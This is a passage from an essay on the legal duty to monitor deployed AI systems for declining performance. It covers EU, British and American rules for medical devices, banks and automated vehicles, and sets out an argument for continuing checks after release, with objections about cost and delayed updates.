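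Article 10, on data curation, requires a provider to record where its data came from, how it labelled and cleaned the data, and what it assumed they measure. The provider must also look for gaps and harmful biases. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the setting where the system will be used, and free of errors "to the best extent possible". That qualification makes sense, since even ImageNet's test labels were wrong for almost 6% of images.

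Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, make sure that the inputs they control suit the system's purpose, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank meets the monitoring duty by complying with the EU's financial rules on internal governance. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. A hospital should keep them longer, because the sample plan for the invented alert measures sensitivity over 12 months and the team may need to replay the baseline data.

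Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan. Some of the data will come from deployers. The article doesn't specify a measure, an interval or an acceptable drop in performance, so its effect will depend on how closely the authorities examine the plans.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

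It isn't yet clear where the high-risk category ends. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the European Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying systems. MedTech Europe, an industry association, replied that the guidelines could leave legal uncertainty about devices that combine written rules with AI.

Medical devices also come under the Medical Devices Regulation, which already requires surveillance after sale. Afdideh and colleagues note that manufacturers have to satisfy both this regulation and the AI Act. Article 72 of the AI Act lets manufacturers add its monitoring requirements to their existing surveillance plans if the protection is equivalent. They will continue to report deaths and injuries under the device rules.

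### British duties and the 44 recommendations

Since June 2025, device manufacturers in Great Britain have had to keep a surveillance plan and report serious incidents within 15 days. The NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* (2023) explains what hospitals and other adopters have to do. The developer is legally responsible for keeping a medical device safe, but adopters must help the developer monitor the device and assess the effect of updates to it. The guidance describes this monitoring as a legal requirement in England and Wales under DCB0160, a clinical-safety standard. Adopters should report concerns internally, to the developer, and through Yellow Card, the national scheme for reporting problems with medicines and devices.

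The guidance also warns adopters not to assume that the developer will bear full liability for harm, because the law hasn't settled who is liable. If drift makes a system less accurate for one group of patients, the hospital could face a claim under the Equality Act 2010. The guidance recommends continuous monitoring but doesn't state what to measure or how large a decline should prompt action.

Some products fall outside the device rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, has confirmed that software isn't a medical device under the current framework if it is intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Such software can still attribute a father's illness to the patient, as Canvas Medical's agent did.

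In September 2025, the MHRA set up an independent advisory commission to propose reforms. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Its 44 recommendations appeared on 10 September 2026 in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The recommendations would replace a single approval with monitoring throughout a device's life. New models could enter use under close supervision and receive fuller authorisation once shown to be safe and effective.

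According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommends clear and, where appropriate, standard ways to report and share performance information (recommendation 18). It also recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers state who is responsible for each risk control (recommendation 28). According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission also wants a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, and fines for those that break the law. It found that many suppliers classify their own AI products as Class I, the lowest-risk class of device, which leaves regulators with little information about them.

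The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026), but this didn't change the law. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists ten priorities for the following year, including stronger checks after sale. A health bill would create the power to set up a new licensing system for devices, but the law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the bill leaves the details to later regulations.

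### Why gradual decline escapes case-by-case reporting

American medical device law shows why regulators need a separate way to learn about declining performance. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

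Babic and colleagues reviewed the database's records on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the review covered 943 adverse events across 823 devices and concluded that the system was insufficient for assessing whether these devices are safe and effective. That is slightly more than one event per device over as long as 14 years. A number that low could mean that the devices are very safe, that few patients encountered them, or that nobody connected the harm with the software. The review also points out that covariate shift and concept drift aren't adverse events in themselves, so no one can report them as such.

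Suppose the invented alert's sensitivity slowly falls from 80% to 70%. It now misses 150 cases a month, up from 100. Staff know that the alert misses some patients, so no single miss looks like a malfunction. The alert would have missed 100 of the 150 without the decline, and nobody can tell which 50 are extra. If staff report one missed case in 200, the hospital's reports rise from six a year to nine. An unchanged alert would produce nine or more reports in about 15% of years by chance.

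The EU's Medical Devices Regulation goes somewhat further. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side effects if it could significantly affect the device's balance of benefits and risks. These reports could reveal a gradual decline in performance, but only if staff recognise and record enough of the incidents.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency accepted comments until 1 December 2025 on what organisations measure after release, which data they use, what prompts a closer assessment, and how they respond to a decline. The document states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so it created no duty to monitor. NIST's report AI 800-4,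 published in March 2026, doesn't create one either.

### The legal status of change-control plans

The FDA has gone further on device updates. Its August 2025 guidance explains how a manufacturer can include a change-control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. Afdideh and colleagues note that these plans can be used in all the main routes to market, from the route for devices similar to existing ones to the route for devices that need the fullest review.

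The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer doesn't have to propose a plan. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, gives the plans their legal effect. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

A plan of this kind allows a manufacturer to change its model but doesn't require the manufacturer to keep the model accurate. A manufacturer that never updates its model needs no plan, even if the model gets worse every year.

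The EU has a narrower provision. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment before the provider can sell the changed system. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn after release if the provider specified them in advance and documented them. Afdideh and colleagues say that the boundary of a substantial modification is still unclear and that EU law has no equivalent to the FDA's procedure.

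Britain has accepted the idea of change-control plans, which set limits on what an adaptive device may alter, but hasn't yet put it into law. Recommendation 6 of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare calls for such plans. The commission's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) record that its members agreed on the need to consider building surveillance into them. That seems right, because tests before release can't show whether an update will work for next year's patients. A plan could, for example, require the provider to publish audit results for each change before making the next.

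### Banks and automated vehicles

On 17 April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew the office's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Under the new guidance, a bank sets its own performance limits, compares predictions with outcomes, and considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model that falls outside those limits.

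The guidance isn't enforceable, but the Federal Reserve notes in it that supervisors may still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices. A bank could therefore face action if its outdated credit model causes heavy losses, though perhaps only after the losses appear.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, so banks have to choose their own controls for them. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI. In the EU, the AI Act requires monitoring of credit-scoring systems from December 2027. A supplier could then be legally required to monitor a model for customers in Frankfurt, even though monitoring the same model for customers in New York would still only be sound practice.

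Vehicle rules have more force, but they too are mostly triggered by events. An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and remedy it free of charge. A software correction sent over the air counts as a recall, so Waymo filed recall reports about school buses and construction zones. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself.

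A separate NHTSA order, last amended in June 2025, requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, the most serious within five days. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't trigger this duty. NHTSA also doesn't collect mileage under the order, so a rise in crashes could mean that the cars have become more dangerous or that more of them are on the road. The defect rules can cover dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, but the manufacturer or the regulator has to notice it first.

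The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to monitor the vehicles' safety in service and report the results. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also provides for monitoring in use, though much of it depends on further regulations.

### The argument for a continuing duty

All of these regimes require someone to respond to known harm, but only some of them require anyone to look for a decline. The argument for making such checks a general duty can be set out in six premises:

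1. Permission to use a system that can harm people rests on evidence of how well it performs.
2. That evidence covers only the people, places and period of the test.
3. Conditions change after release, and performance can fall while the code stays the same.
4. Users and the people affected usually can't detect the fall from individual cases.
5. The provider and the deployer can detect it at a cost that is reasonable given the possible harm.
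6. Anyone who exposes others to a risk, and can check that risk at reasonable cost, should keep checking for as long as the exposure lasts.

It follows that providers and deployers should keep measuring performance, and act on the results, until the system is out of use.

Many models stay accurate for years, as Epic's deterioration index did at Michigan. The argument for a duty to measure performance still holds, even if most models don't decline, because no one can reliably tell in advance which ones will. Users sometimes notice a change quickly, as Michigan's nurses did when sepsis alerts multiplied in April 2020. They are much less likely to notice a slow rise in missed cases, so a duty to measure adds most where users are unlikely to notice failures themselves.

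The claim most open to doubt is that the burden of checking is reasonable. The rural hospital in the earlier example would need about two years to measure its alert's sensitivity accurately. It can't have a duty to do this every quarter, but it can reasonably have a duty to check its data feeds, report harm and contribute results to a larger audit. If even this shared evidence can't show whether a dangerous system works for the hospital's patients, the hospital should limit the system's use. A program that suggests films can do so little harm that the argument supports hardly any duty.

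The last premise is a familiar moral claim. The owner of a lift has to keep inspecting it because passengers can't judge the state of the cable and a certificate from the year of installation doesn't show its present condition. The NHS warns that systems their providers no longer support are more likely to lose performance and need careful monitoring. The lift comparison suggests that a hospital with such a system has to take over the provider's checks or stop using it, because patients are still exposed to the risk.

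### Whether regulators can require methods that nobody agrees on

The FDA has asked organisations how they define a decline in performance, which suggests it isn't ready to prescribe one definition for all of them. Afdideh and colleagues find that neither American nor European rules specify which measurements should lead to an update or rollback, or how well a system must perform.

This is a strong argument against a single national limit on, say, sensitivity, but a weaker one against requiring measurement. Most of the disagreement is about how to estimate accuracy without outcomes, how to adjust for treatment, and how large a drop should matter, whereas counting how many of last week's alerts were true requires no new statistics. A law can require the provider and deployer to choose their measures, intervals and limits in advance, explain the choice, and keep the results. The American bank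 guidance already describes monitoring in this way.

Organisations may choose limits they are sure to meet. If a hospital tolerates a 30-point drop in sensitivity, its alert could miss half of all cases without breaching the plan. Someone independent therefore has to judge whether the limits are strict enough. Regulators could start by publishing the plans for high-risk systems, which would let buyers compare them and make organisations embarrassed to set very lax limits.

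### Who pays for the checks

Mondaq expects the British reforms to increase the burden on both suppliers and users of AI. The sample plan's sensitivity audit for the invented alert takes 900 hours a year. If 40 hospitals each had to carry it out, they would spend a total of 36,000 hours a year.

The 40 hospitals could share most of this work. For a joint audit of 300 records a month, each would contribute seven or eight records, which would take about two hours to review. The combined result, like a registry's average, could hide a fault at a single hospital, so local checks would have to continue.

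The National Commission wants contracts to divide the work so that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as HTN quotes it. However, a small hospital has little bargaining power with the company that supplies its whole record system. It seems fairer for the law to make the provider pay for the shared audit unless the parties agree otherwise. The provider would probably pass the cost on in its price, but before choosing a product, buyers would then see what it costs to keep it safe.

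Money alone won't solve the problem. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a British charity that supported the commission's research, said in the MHRA announcement that the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale required. If it lacks these, a strict duty could lead hospitals to fill in forms without examining patients' records. Regulators could introduce the duty gradually, starting with the systems that could do the most harm.

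### Whether the rules discourage useful updates

If each correction needs months of review, a provider may prefer not to update an ageing model. Suppose a corrected version of the invented alert would restore sensitivity from 70% to 80%. During a six-month review, the existing version would miss 300 cases that the corrected one would have caught. The National Commission found that the current British framework doesn't easily allow the timely updates that models need. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that stopping updates isn't workable because the system would gradually become less suited to its surroundings.

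The AI Act's exemption for older systems could make this worse. A provider whose product is on the market before the new duties start may avoid a major redesign to stay exempt, even if it would make the product safer. A fixed date by which every high-risk system must comply would remove this incentive, though some providers might withdraw old products that still work well.

The objection applies mainly to rules on changing a model. A duty to measure performance doesn't prevent updates, and good measurements make it easier to show that an update is necessary. But a provider that must document declines it can't quickly correct has a reason not to look for them carefully. A duty to monitor therefore works best with a change-control plan that allows prompt, tested corrections.

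Such a plan can't cover everything. Few plans written in 2019 would have allowed for a new virus that changed what a fever was likely to indicate. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it tells users about the model's limitations and considers controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A device regulator could allow a temporary correction on similar terms, with an end date and a labelled sample of current patients. The hospital would still need its fallback, because a rushed correction can be worse than the original fault.
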